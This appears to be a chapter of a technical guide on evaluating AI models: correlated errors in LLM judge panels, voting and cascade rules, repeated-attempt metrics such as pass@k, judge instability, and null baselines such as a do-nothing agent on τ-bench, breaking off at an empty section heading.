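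The available evidence suggests that models newer than Kohli's judges, which date from 2024 and 2025, would not err in more varied ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied how often models choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice tests. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, when both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this, since models that gave the correct answer would all be marked wrong for the same choice.

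Two studies from autumn 2026 found little benefit from voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested juries that took the median rating on seven datasets, including juries with stronger models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro. No jury was clearly better than the most accurate single judge.

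Asking one judge several times gives even less information than asking several judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated verdicts from the same Qwen3 judge on a set of difficult comparisons. At a correlation of 0.95, five verdicts carry about as much information as 1.04 independent votes. The smallest Qwen3 judge was right 46.3% of the time with one verdict and 48.2% with a majority of five. For juries of this kind, a formula that assumed independence typically misjudged the majority's accuracy by 8 or 9 points, while one that included the correlation was typically within a point.

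### Voting rules that model the overlap

If an evaluator knows which judges tend to err together, a voting rule can give less weight to their agreement. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, do this with a model borrowed from physics, where it describes how neighbouring atoms in a magnet align. Let Jⱼ be 1 if judge j votes yes and 0 if it votes no. For an item whose true label is y, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

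exp(Σⱼ hⱼJⱼ + Σⱼ﹤ₖ WⱼₖJⱼJₖ)

hⱼ describes how readily judge j votes yes, which depends on the true label. Wⱼₖ is positive if judges j and k tend to vote yes together, and zero if neither affects what the other's vote implies. In the simpler version, W is the same for both labels, and the best rule is a weighted vote with adjusted weights. In the fuller version, W also depends on the label, so the rule uses pairs of votes as well as single votes. The method needs no human labels because it alternates between estimating the labels and estimating h and W.

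One of their constructed examples has three judges that vote no, yes and yes, although judges 1 and 3 nearly always agree. This pattern of votes occurs on 0.48% of items whose true label is no and 0.02% of those whose true label is yes, so if the labels are equally common, "no" is about 25 times as likely as "yes". Multiplying the judges' individual rates, as if the judges were independent, instead gives "yes" a probability of 97%. The example shows that assuming independence can reverse the answer, though the pattern is very rare by construction.

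With ten judges, including Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, the method did much better than ordinary voting on three real tasks.

| Task | Simple majority | Weighted vote assuming independence | Ising model, W fixed | Ising model, W varies with the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer the question? | 80.4% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69.5% | 69.4% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
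| Is a summary accurate? | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% | 80.1% |

These gains need not contradict Kohli, who argues that no weighting can extract a third independent vote from a panel with about two effective votes. Kohli tested only three methods, and the number of effective votes describes how well an average of the votes works. A rule that uses the pattern of votes can do better. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove this for an extreme case in which each judge alone is no better than a coin toss, but the judges vote alike much more often when the true label is yes. A weighted vote does no better than chance in this case, while a rule based on how strongly the judges agree becomes almost perfect as the panel grows.

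The practical gain is less certain. About half of the summaries were accurate, so a simple majority vote, at 56.1% accuracy, was barely better than guessing. Weighting the votes without modelling overlap recovered most of the lost accuracy. The table compares voting rules only with each other, so it does not show whether the Ising model would beat the best single judge. With ten judges, the fuller version has to estimate 45 values of W for each label, which takes far more items than many evaluations have.

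*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) takes a related approach, separating the quality of an output from features that sway all the judges, such as length or style. It reduced errors by up to 26.8% across 12 benchmarks. An evaluator who already has votes from a large panel can try either method with little extra effort, but should check the result against human labels.

### Checking verdicts on which the judges agree

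Many evaluators send an output to a person or a more expensive check only when the judges disagree. This misses any error that all the judges share. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) studied this problem by having three small open models judge, without looking anything up, whether short factual claims were true. The false claims were made by changing a number or a name in true ones.

The three judges all accepted the same 15.9% of the claims with a changed number that GPT-4o could identify as false, about three times the share expected if their errors were independent. For changed names, they all accepted the same 3.1%, about 18 times the expected share. The ratio is larger for names because independent judges would almost never all accept the same changed name.

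JuryProbe first tests the panel on labelled false claims. It treats the panel as risky if the judges' false accepts have an average correlation above 0.15, unanimous false accepts are more than 1.5 times as common as independence predicts, and the result is statistically significant (p < 0.05). The same judges then recheck every claim that a risky panel accepted by majority, this time with a trusted source. In the results below, the false claims contain changed numbers, and each test uses 150 true and 150 false claims.

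| Claims checked against a source | False claims accepted | True claims accepted | Judge calls with a source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7% | 58.1% | 0 |
| Those on which the judges disagreed | 20.1% | 76.2% | 420 |
| Those the panel accepted (JuryProbe) | 0% | 58.1% | 454 |
| All | 0% | 100% | 900 |

Checking only disagreements used nearly as many calls as JuryProbe but accepted a fifth of the false claims. JuryProbe accepted none, but it never rechecked rejected claims, so 42% of the true ones stayed rejected. Checking every claim accepted all the true claims and none of the false ones. The calls cost very little, so JuryProbe makes sense mainly when trusted sources are expensive to obtain.

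The test behind the perfect scores was easy because each source directly contradicted the altered claim. A panel of larger models accepted 44 of 190 false scientific claims by majority vote without sources, and 2 after reading the relevant abstracts. When the small panel got its evidence from a simple keyword search, it accepted fewer false claims (about 2%, down from 21.1%) but also fewer true ones (about 33%, down from 59.5%).

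The statistical test only determines whether to use sources, and Zhou and Lin attribute the improvement to the sources themselves. Passing the test does not guarantee that a panel is safe. For claims that contradicted themselves, where the judges rarely made the same mistake, the test correctly indicated that the panel did not need sources. Checking all of those claims against a source would have increased false accepts from 1.3% to 13.8%.

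### Why agreement is not accuracy

Evaluators often report Krippendorff's alpha, which measures how far a group of graders agree beyond chance:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Alpha is 1 when the graders always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. Unlike Cohen's kappa, it works with any number of graders, and it can handle missing grades. It can also weight disagreements by how far apart the grades are, so a 4 and a 5 count as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5.

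Alpha is calculated without the correct answers, so it cannot detect an error that every judge makes. It can also be low when the majority is accurate. The three graders from the previous section are each right on 90% of outputs, with independent errors. If 40% of the outputs are correct, any two graders disagree on 18% of outputs, compared with about 49% expected by chance, which gives an alpha of 0.63. By a common convention, that is too low for even tentative conclusions, yet the graders' majority is right 97.2% of the time. Three copies of one grader would have an alpha of 1 but be right only 90% of the time.

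A low alpha does not show that a panel is independent either. Kohli's judges had alphas of 0.55 to 0.58 on the language datasets, but their errors overlapped heavily. Alpha is more useful for finding unclear instructions or a judge that applies the rubric differently from the others. Inspect can calculate alpha, but most of its rules for combining verdicts discard the individual ratings. UK AISI therefore advises using the "collect" option, which keeps them.

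*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that when people disagree about an output, comparing a model judge with their pooled label can make the judge seem as good as a person, or better. Evaluators who keep each person's label can report results separately for clear and disputed items.

### Testing a panel before adding to it

The evaluator can start by having every judge grade a labelled sample like the one used to measure a single scorer. Kohli's estimate of effective votes stabilized once the sample reached about 200 to 300 items, but those judges were wrong about a third of the time, so 200 items contained about 65 errors per judge. Judges that are right 95% of the time would need about 1,300 items to produce as many errors, unless the evaluator includes harder outputs.

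The evaluator can use the sample to calculate the error correlation for each pair of judges, the effective number of votes, and the accuracy of each judge, of the majority vote and of unanimous verdicts. The correlations are worth calculating separately for false accepts and false rejects, because a panel may share one kind of error and not the other. If the majority is no more accurate than the best judge, the evaluator can use that judge alone and spend the savings on more human labels. Ideally, the evaluator would confirm this choice on fresh items.

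The judges' errors should also be independent of the evaluated model's. Kim and colleagues graded models using another model's answers as the key. They found that this overrated models less accurate than the one supplying the key, especially those from the same company, because mistakes they shared with it were marked correct. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own. Excluding the evaluated model from the panel is therefore not enough if a closely related model remains.

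When a panel needs improvement, a different kind of scorer usually adds more than another language model. Three judges with a correlation of 0.391 are worth 1.68 independent votes. Adding six more like them raises the total to 2.18, while adding one equally accurate scorer with independent errors raises it to 2.52, as much as a panel of 100 similar judges. That scorer could be a test suite for code, a check against sources for factual claims, or a person for essays or plans. It should be more than a fourth vote, because three judges that share an error would outvote it. The evaluator can let it overrule them on the points it checks reliably.

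Scorers with different designs can still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested a judge that was not a language model, and on 82 of the 83 items where it was confidently wrong, the median of three language models gave the same answer. If another language model is the only practical addition, how its errors differ from those of the existing scorers matters more than its overall accuracy. Li and colleagues replaced one or two of the strongest judges in panels of five and seven with models that ranked 15th or lower out of 32. The new panels had more varied errors, and their majority votes were 0.1 to 1.1 points more accurate.

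## Repeating attempts and grading in stages

An evaluator can collect several verdicts on one item without a panel. Rerunning the model on the item shows how much its performance varies, and regrading the same output shows how much the scorer's verdicts vary. An evaluator can also grade in stages, using a cheap scorer first and an expensive one only where necessary. A log with five verdicts for one item could come from any of these procedures, so evaluators should state which one they used when they publish results.

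### Rules for repeated attempts

Suppose a model has a 0.7 chance of solving an item on each of five independent attempts. The item's expected score then depends heavily on the rule for combining the results.

| Rule | Question it answers | Calculation | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | How often does a single attempt succeed? | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| pass@5 | Does at least one of five attempts succeed? | 1 − 0.3⁵ | 0.998 |
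| Maximum | How good is the best attempt? | Same as pass@5 for right/wrong verdicts | 0.998 |
| Majority | Do more than half of the attempts succeed? | 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ | 0.837 |
| pass^5 | Do all five attempts succeed? | 0.7⁵ | 0.168 |

The mean predicts what a user gets from one try. pass@k suits tasks where someone can recognise a success, such as a programmer who generates five programs and keeps one that passes reliable tests. It also suits tests of dangerous capabilities, because an attacker can keep trying. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. pass^k suits work that nobody checks, such as an agent issuing refunds on its own.

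A majority of verdicts is harder to interpret, because a user without the answer key can't calculate it. A user can ask five times and take the most common answer, but the result may differ. Suppose the correct answer is Paris and the model answers Paris, Paris, Lyon, Nice and Lille. Most of the verdicts are "incorrect", even though the most common answer is right. Inspect's majority rule counts verdicts. In the LM Evaluation Harness, an evaluator can set up filters that pick the most common answer before scoring.

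When a scorer gives partial credit, the maximum over repeated runs can be far above the mean. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, resets the software to the same state before every run. Even so, three runs on one task scored between 0.000 and 0.679. On an expenses task, a Gemini model scored 0.10, 0.10 and 0.70, a mean of 0.30.

Evaluators often run more than k attempts and average over every possible set of k, which gives a steadier estimate. If c of n attempts succeed, the estimates are

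pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. Suppose five of six attempts succeed. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six, and five of them leave out the failure, so the estimate of pass^4 is 5/15, or 0.33. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power would give 0.48. That shortcut overestimates pass^k on average.

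These rules also magnify scoring errors. Suppose a scorer has sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, and its errors are independent across attempts. A model that never succeeds would have a measured pass@5 of 41% (1 − 0.9⁵), and one that always succeeds would have a measured pass^5 of 59% (0.9⁵). An evaluator who reports pass@k for large k should therefore check the successful attempts with a more accurate scorer.

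### Defaults in two harnesses

The LM Evaluation Harness keeps only the first repeat by default, so an evaluator who sets 64 repeats without changing that default generates 64 outputs but gets a score based only on the first. Inspect takes the mean by default, which has the same expected score, 0.70 in the example, but is less noisy. The mean of five attempts has a standard deviation of 0.20, compared with 0.46 for the first attempt alone.

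Both harnesses also offer pass@k. Inspect adds pass^k and a rule that passes an item if at least a chosen number of attempts succeed. According to UK AISI, changing only the number of attempts in Inspect leaves the task's rule unchanged. This can accidentally make a test easier. If a task requires at least two successes in five attempts, a model with a 0.3 chance of success per attempt passes 47% of the time. Raising the number of attempts to ten while still requiring two successes increases this to 85%.

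Inspect can apply several rules to the same attempts, so an evaluator can report both the mean and pass@5 without running more attempts. It is best to choose the headline rule before seeing the results.

### Consistency on easy questions

Models with the same average score can differ in reliability. Suppose Model A has a 70% chance of solving each item on any attempt, while Model B always solves 70% of the items and never solves the rest. Both average 70%. Model A has a pass@5 (at least one success in five attempts) of 99.8% and a pass^5 (success on all five) of 16.8%, while Model B scores 70% on both. More attempts would therefore help only Model A's users.

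Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured consistency on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark, from Google DeepMind, has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with one original prompt and three close variants. The researchers sampled each prompt six times, and the main score counts a family as solved only if all 16 answers, four for each prompt, are right, as Faisal explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (2026).

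The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. All five scored 100% when they had four attempts and needed only one success. Requiring success on all four attempts separated them, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4% and an average of 85.8%.

The 85.8% is higher than it would be if errors were spread evenly. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If its errors were independent and the prompts equally difficult, it would get all 16 answers right in 70% of families (0.978¹⁶). It did so in 92.4%, so its errors were concentrated in a few families. Across all models, 73% of wrong answers were failures of visual perception.

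Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four tries, so the benchmark has a higher share of troublesome questions than ordinary use. It therefore does not show how often models fail on everyday questions. Human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the leading models. Their average can't be compared with the 85.8%, because the raters did not have to be right 16 times.

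### Why repeats are not new items

Five attempts at the France question give a better estimate of how well a model answers that question, but they add no information about other capitals. A standard error should therefore use one averaged score per item. If an evaluator runs 100 items five times and treats the results as 500 separate items, the standard error will be too small.

For n items with K attempts each, the variance of the average score is

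(V + W/K) / n

V is the variance between items in the model's chance of success, and W is the average variance between attempts at the same item. More attempts per item reduce only W's contribution to the standard error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives an example in which items' success chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. For 100 such items, the standard errors are as follows.

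| Attempts per item | Correct standard error | Treating every attempt as a new item |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 2 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Unlimited | 2.9 | 0 |

Going from one attempt to two removes a third of the variance, and no number of attempts can remove more than two-thirds. Model B either always or never solves a given item, so repeats would not reduce its standard error. An evaluator needs more items to get the standard error below 2.9 points in this example.

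Inspect normally calculates the standard error from one combined score per item. If the evaluator turns off the combining rule, Inspect uses the individual attempts, and the standard error is usually too small unless the evaluator groups the attempts by item. Related items cause a similar problem. Kelly and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole families of items, as Rojas notes in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (2026).

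Repeats are more valuable when the claim concerns a fixed set of tasks, for example that a new scaffold solves more of SWE-bench Verified. Differences between tasks matter less in that case, because both scaffolds are tested on the same ones. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts on this benchmark from three models in two scaffolds. The score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was picked. Its standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting meant to minimise randomness. The agents' attempts often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and small early differences led to different solutions.

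*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an analysis of these repeated runs which found that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs, and a 1-point improvement about 36. A standard calculation gives the same figures. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of d points, each system needs

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.5² / d²

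runs. Halving the improvement quadruples the number of runs, so many claims of a one-point gain rest on far too few.

### Grading the same output again

A model judge can give different verdicts on the same output. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times. The flip rate, meaning the share of verdicts that differed from the judge's most common one, averaged 13.6%. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but 28% of questions had flip rates above 20%, and one reached 56%. Rates above 50% are possible because the judge could also declare a tie.

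Yagubyan used the majority of all 50 verdicts as the reference. A single verdict matched it 86.6% of the time, a majority of three about 90%, and a majority of 11 reached 95%. The results varied widely between questions. For the 15 questions with flip rates of at least 10%, it took 15 verdicts to match the reference 90% of the time, and even 50 were not enough for 95%. If a judge prefers one answer 55% of the time, a majority of 11 will choose it only 63% of the time, and a tie may be the fairest verdict. A sensible procedure is to grade everything a few times, then use the remaining budget on the questions where the verdicts differ.

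The 13.6% probably overstates the flip rate in ordinary use, because Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality. The study also presented the answers in random order, so some flips may come from the order rather than chance. The reference is only the judge's own usual verdict, and if that verdict is wrong, more repeats make the judge more consistently wrong.

Setting the temperature to 0 lowered the flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a stronger judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared two models' answers to 50 prompts in each of ten runs at temperature 0. Its verdict was the same in all ten runs for only 80% of the prompts, and two runs disagreed on an average of 6.4% of prompts. The same model won overall in every run.

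This stability is expected, because flips in opposite directions partly cancel in a total. Yagubyan calculates that a 100-question benchmark would have about 14 outcomes per run that differ from the judge's usual verdicts. If the flips are independent, the number of wins would have a standard deviation of only about 3. Noise of this size can reverse a ranking only when the scores are close. The flips matter more when the evaluator uses individual verdicts, for example to choose which outputs to study.

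Grading five new attempts once each usually gives a better estimate of a model's success rate than grading one attempt five times. Suppose the model has a 0.7 chance of success and the judge randomly gets 10% of verdicts wrong. The average verdict has a standard deviation of 0.21 with five new attempts and 0.39 with one attempt graded five times, because new attempts average out the model's variation as well as the judge's. Regrading makes more sense when each attempt takes a lot of time or money, as with agents that run for hours.

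### Grading a pair in both orders

When a judge compares two answers, the evaluator can show it the pair in both orders. An answer wins only if the judge picks it both times. If the judge's pick changes, the evaluator can record a tie or ask a person to decide. Using both orders doubles the number of judgements, but it can reveal a position bias that repeating the same order would miss.

Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, tested this with four small open models as judges and removed randomness from their replies. On 100 pairs of answers, repeating a comparison in the same order never changed the verdict, but swapping the answers changed 19 to 47 verdicts, depending on the judge. An evaluator who only repeated the test would have concluded that the judges were reliable.

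On a larger set of 534 pairs, the judges' original verdicts agreed with the reference 60% to 69% of the time when the winner stayed the same after the order was swapped. When the winner changed, they agreed only 47% to 51% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Counting those pairs as ties therefore loses little information. Larger judges may depend less on order, so evaluators should measure this effect for the judge they use.

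The order in which a judge sees two answers can create a false winner. Suppose two equally good models each win 30 of 100 comparisons on merit, and in the other 40 the judge picks whichever answer comes second. If Model B's answers always come second, it wins 70 to 30. If the judge sees each pair in both orders and split verdicts count as ties, each model wins 30 and the other 40 are ties. Randomising the order takes fewer judgements and removes the advantage on average, but chance then decides the verdict on each of those 40 pairs.

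Neither swapping nor repetition removes other biases, such as a judge's preference for longer answers. If every pass has the same bias, the expected squared error of the average score over K independent passes is

bias² + variance/K

where the variance is that of a single pass. With a bias of 5 points and a standard deviation of 3, the typical error is 5.8 points after one pass, 5.1 after ten and never less than 5. To find such a bias, the evaluator has to change something about the scoring or compare it with human labels. In Yagubyan's study, rewording the judge's prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, which repeats with the original wording would not have revealed.

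### Accepting at the first success

Inspect's `cascade` function runs scorers in order and stops as soon as one accepts the output. An evaluator might put exact text matching first and a model judge second, so that the judge grades only the outputs that don't match. If 60% of outputs match exactly, this cuts calls to the judge by 60%.

False accepts add up under this rule. Suppose the first scorer accepts 2% of wrong outputs and the second accepts 10%, with independent errors. Of 1,000 wrong outputs, the first accepts 20 and passes on 980. The second accepts 98 of those, so the cascade accepts 118 in total:

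1 − 0.98 × 0.90 = 0.118, or 11.8%

If the errors are not independent, the total is between 10% and 12%. The cascade gives the same verdicts as the "any" rule for a panel but runs fewer scorers. Its false-accept rate cannot be lower than that of its most lenient stage, because no later scorer can overturn an acceptance. UK AISI therefore advises against early scorers that are prone to false positives. If the first scorer accepted 30% of wrong outputs, the example cascade would accept 37%, and a perfect judge would reduce that only to 30%.

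The cascade also treats missing verdicts differently from the rest of Inspect. If the text matcher rejects an output and the judge's reply is unreadable, the cascade returns the last verdict it has, which is "incorrect". A judge used alone would leave the item unscored. A correct answer in unusual wording can therefore become a false reject when the judge's reply is unreadable.

Inspect keeps a record of which scorer settled each output. Evaluators can use it to pick a sample from each stage for human review and to find items where the judge gave no verdict.

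### Escalating only uncertain verdicts

Another kind of cascade accepts a judge's verdict, favourable or not, only when the judge is confident. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) introduces one for comparing pairs of answers. A cheap judge evaluates each pair first. If its confidence is below a threshold, the pair goes to a stronger judge, and if no judge is confident enough, the pair gets no verdict.

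The thresholds come from a sample of usually 500 pairs with human labels. The evaluator chooses the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with people, say 10%. The procedure starts with a very strict threshold and lowers it in steps. At each step, it calculates an upper confidence bound on the disagreement rate among the pairs the judge would settle, and stops before the bound exceeds 10%.

Suppose 200 labelled pairs are above a threshold and the judge disagrees with people on 12 of them. The observed rate is 6% and the 90% upper bound is about 9%, so the threshold is acceptable. A lower threshold might include 250 pairs with 20 disagreements. The observed rate of 8% is within the limit, but the upper bound of almost 11% exceeds it, so the procedure keeps the higher threshold. If the new pairs resemble the labelled ones, the true disagreement rate will be within the limit at least 90% of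 the time.

This margin made a large difference in tests on summaries. When Jung and colleagues relied on the observed rate alone with GPT-4 as the judge, they reached the target of 90% agreement in only 47.5% of 1,000 random splits of the data. The cascade, which used the upper bound, reached it in 90.8%.

The procedure also needs a good measure of confidence. Judges were overconfident when they stated their confidence in words, and also when the probability of the chosen verdict was used as the measure. Jung and colleagues instead showed each judge several sets of examples labelled by people, had it judge the pair once with each set, and averaged the probabilities. For GPT-4, this roughly halved the gap between confidence and actual agreement.

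On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 alone agreed with people about 78% of the time. With a target of 85% agreement, a cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 settled 63.2% of pairs and met the target in 91% of splits. GPT-4 settled only 17.5% of those pairs. But each judge had to grade a pair five times to measure its confidence, so the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as a single pass with GPT-4. A version that graded each pair once per judge cost 34% less than GPT-4 alone and settled almost as many pairs (60.9%). These judges are old, so the costs and coverage are a poor guide to current models, though the method for setting thresholds still applies.

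Escalating when a panel disagrees, as in the previous section, misses errors that all the judges share. A confidence threshold can miss them too, but the human labels show how often a judge is confidently wrong, and the threshold is raised to account for those errors. The guarantee applies to the settled pairs as a whole, so the disagreement rate could still be higher for one model's answers than for another's.

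Human graders also agreed with each other less on the unsettled pairs (81.5%) than on the settled ones (90.2%). An evaluator who leaves them out reports a win rate only for the clearer comparisons. Having people grade the unsettled pairs would complete the result, but at 63.2% coverage that means 368 of every 1,000 pairs.

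## Running baselines that do no real work

For a null baseline, the evaluator replaces the model with something that lacks the tested ability, such as a program that returns an empty answer. The rest of the harness, including the tasks, scorer and averaging, stays the same. If the baseline scores well, a real model's score is weak evidence of ability. Most null baselines need no human labels and cost almost nothing to run.

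| Baseline | What it does | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | Picks an option at random | Too few options, or too many tries |
| Most frequent answer | Always gives the commonest answer | An unbalanced answer key |
| Empty output | Returns nothing | A scorer that gives credit for missing work |
| Do-nothing agent | Ends the task without acting | Tasks that are already "solved" at the start |
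| All possible answers | Lists every option, or everything in the database | Text matching that ignores extra content |
| Fixed text | Gives the same reply to every item | A judge that rewards form over content |
| Partial input | Has a real model answer without the question or the image | Clues in what remains, or memorised items |

### Guessing once and guessing many times

If 70 of 100 yes/no questions have the answer "yes", random guessing scores 50% but always answering "yes" scores 70%, so the evaluator should compare the model's score with 70%.

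The baseline also needs the same scoring rule for repeated attempts as the model. On four-option questions, a random guesser has a pass@5 (at least one success in five attempts) of 76% and a pass^5 (success on all five) of 0.1%. A model with a pass@5 of 80% on such a test is therefore only about four percentage points above chance.

A similar problem arises when an evaluator tries many prompts and reports the best result. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, propose comparing the best of t prompts with the best of t random guessers. If F(k) is the chance that one guesser gets at most k of n questions right, the chance that all t guessers do so is F(k)^t. The expected score of the best guesser is therefore

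(1/n) × Σ k × [F(k)^t − F(k − 1)^t]

where the sum runs over k from 0 to n, and F(−1) is 0. On 100 two-option questions, the best of ten guessers scores 57.5% on average. One guesser has only a 2.8% chance of getting at least 60 right, but the chance that at least one of ten does so is 25%. With 1,000 questions, it would take more than 10,000 guessers to reach an expected best score of 57.5%.

Yauney and Mimno tested six small open models on 16 tasks, trying up to 200 sets of worked examples in the prompt. The best prompt beat ordinary random guessing in 255 of 288 experiments. In 56 of those 255 (22%), it did not beat the best of as many random guessers as there were prompts. Stronger models would probably produce fewer such results, since the researchers chose a setting where scores were close to chance. This stricter baseline applies only to the questions used to choose the prompt. If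 the evaluator then runs the chosen prompt once on fresh questions, the ordinary baseline is enough.

Some tests also let the model say that it doesn't know. *DrugTargetWorld* (2026), which tests AI agents on simulated medical data, normally gives half credit for answering "unknown" to a question about the direction of an effect. Guessing by coin flip earns the same on average, so the scoring doesn't favour one over the other.

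### Hiding the question or the image

A partial-input baseline gives a real model only part of the input it should need. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on SNLI and MNLI, whose three labels describe how a second sentence relates to a first, but showed it only the second sentence. It was right on about 67% of SNLI items and 53% of MNLI items, while guessing would get about a third. The people who wrote the sentences had left clues in them, such as the word "nobody", which often signalled a contradiction.

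The same test works for images. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?*, found that Gemini Pro scored 42.9% on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions about images, without seeing the images. For multiple-choice tests, the evaluator can show the options and hide the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, found that models can often answer popular benchmarks correctly from the options alone. They recommend asking for a free-form answer and having a model compare it with the reference answer.

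A high partial-input score can come from clues in the remaining text or from items the model saw in training. It doesn't prove that the model ignores the question or image when it has them. Suppose a model scores 60% with the images and 43% without them. The images help, but the 60% is poor evidence of visual ability because the model could get most of it from text alone.

The evaluator can remove items that models answer correctly without the missing input, but one correct answer could be a guess. If one were enough, a model guessing at random on four-option questions would cause about a quarter of the items to be removed. It is safer to remove only items that several models answer correctly in repeated attempts.

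### The agent that did nothing on τ-bench

τ-bench tests customer-service agents. A language model plays the customer, and the agent can look up and change records in a company database while following the company's policy. According to Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025), in *τ-bench*, the harness compares the database at the end of the conversation with the correct final state. Some tasks also require particular text in the agent's replies.

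Some customers ask for things that the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the ticket, refuses the refund and leaves the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing leaves the database in the same state, so it passes if the task requires no text. Zhu and colleagues found that a do-nothing agent passed 19 of the 50 airline tasks (38%) and 6% of the retail tasks.

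One source reports that a do-nothing agent scored 38% on the airline tasks, beating a GPT-4o agent that scored 35%. Slides by Zhu, in *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, also give 38% for the do-nothing agent but attribute the 35% to o3-mini-high, so it is unclear which model the do-nothing agent beat.

A second trivial agent, which printed everything in the database, scored 40% on airline tasks and 9.6% on retail tasks. It passed the extra tasks because the scorer checked only whether the output contained a piece of text from the database. Each agent's score is the same under pass@k and pass^k for any k, since it behaves identically on every attempt. A real agent's pass^k usually falls as k rises, so requiring success on more attempts makes the do-nothing agent look better by comparison.

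Several strong models also scored below 38% on the public leaderboard run by Kapoor and colleagues. With a general-purpose scaffold, GPT-5 scored 30% and o3 20%, while Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54%. But another fault partly explains the low scores. τ-bench grades a conversation only if it ends in a recognised way, and many conversations with this scaffold didn't. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) replayed the agents' actions and graded them properly, which raised the scaffold's average accuracy across nine models from 30% to 43% on 41 of the tasks.

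### How far the repairs went

Zhu and colleagues' research group later released a patch for τ-bench. UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist* says that a do-nothing agent can no longer score as high as 38%, but does not explain what changed. As a general remedy, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, by Zhu, Jin and colleagues, recommends scoring the process as well as the outcome. For the refund task, the scorer could check that the agent looked up the ticket and told the customer that it was non-refundable.

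The benchmark's successor, τ²-bench, has only partly adopted this kind of check. According to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), the March 2026 release still scores airline tasks by the final database and any required text. An agent that sends one useless message and ends the conversation could therefore pass some of them. The release adds a model judge to 112 retail tasks to check statements about the conversation, but only 40 of those tasks contain any such statements.

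Empty replies can cause the opposite problem. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese version of τ-bench, reports that the current τ-bench software treats empty replies as technical faults, retries them up to three times and then leaves the attempt out of the score. Under this rule, Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, scored 93.3% on the airline tasks, the highest of 11 models and above GPT-5.6 Sol at 85.3%. When Yano and colleagues counted empty replies and malformed tool calls as failures, Qwen's score fell to 28.7%, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 87.3%.

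An agent that always returned an empty reply would have no scored attempts under the original rule, so an evaluator who runs a null baseline should check the number of scored items as well as the average. Rerunning the baseline is also worthwhile whenever the tasks change. The leaderboard now has a cleaned airline set, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which keeps 26 of the 50 tasks. Its maintainers removed tasks for faults such as wrong answer keys and unclear instructions, but a do-nothing agent might still pass some of the remaining tasks.

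### One fixed reply to every question

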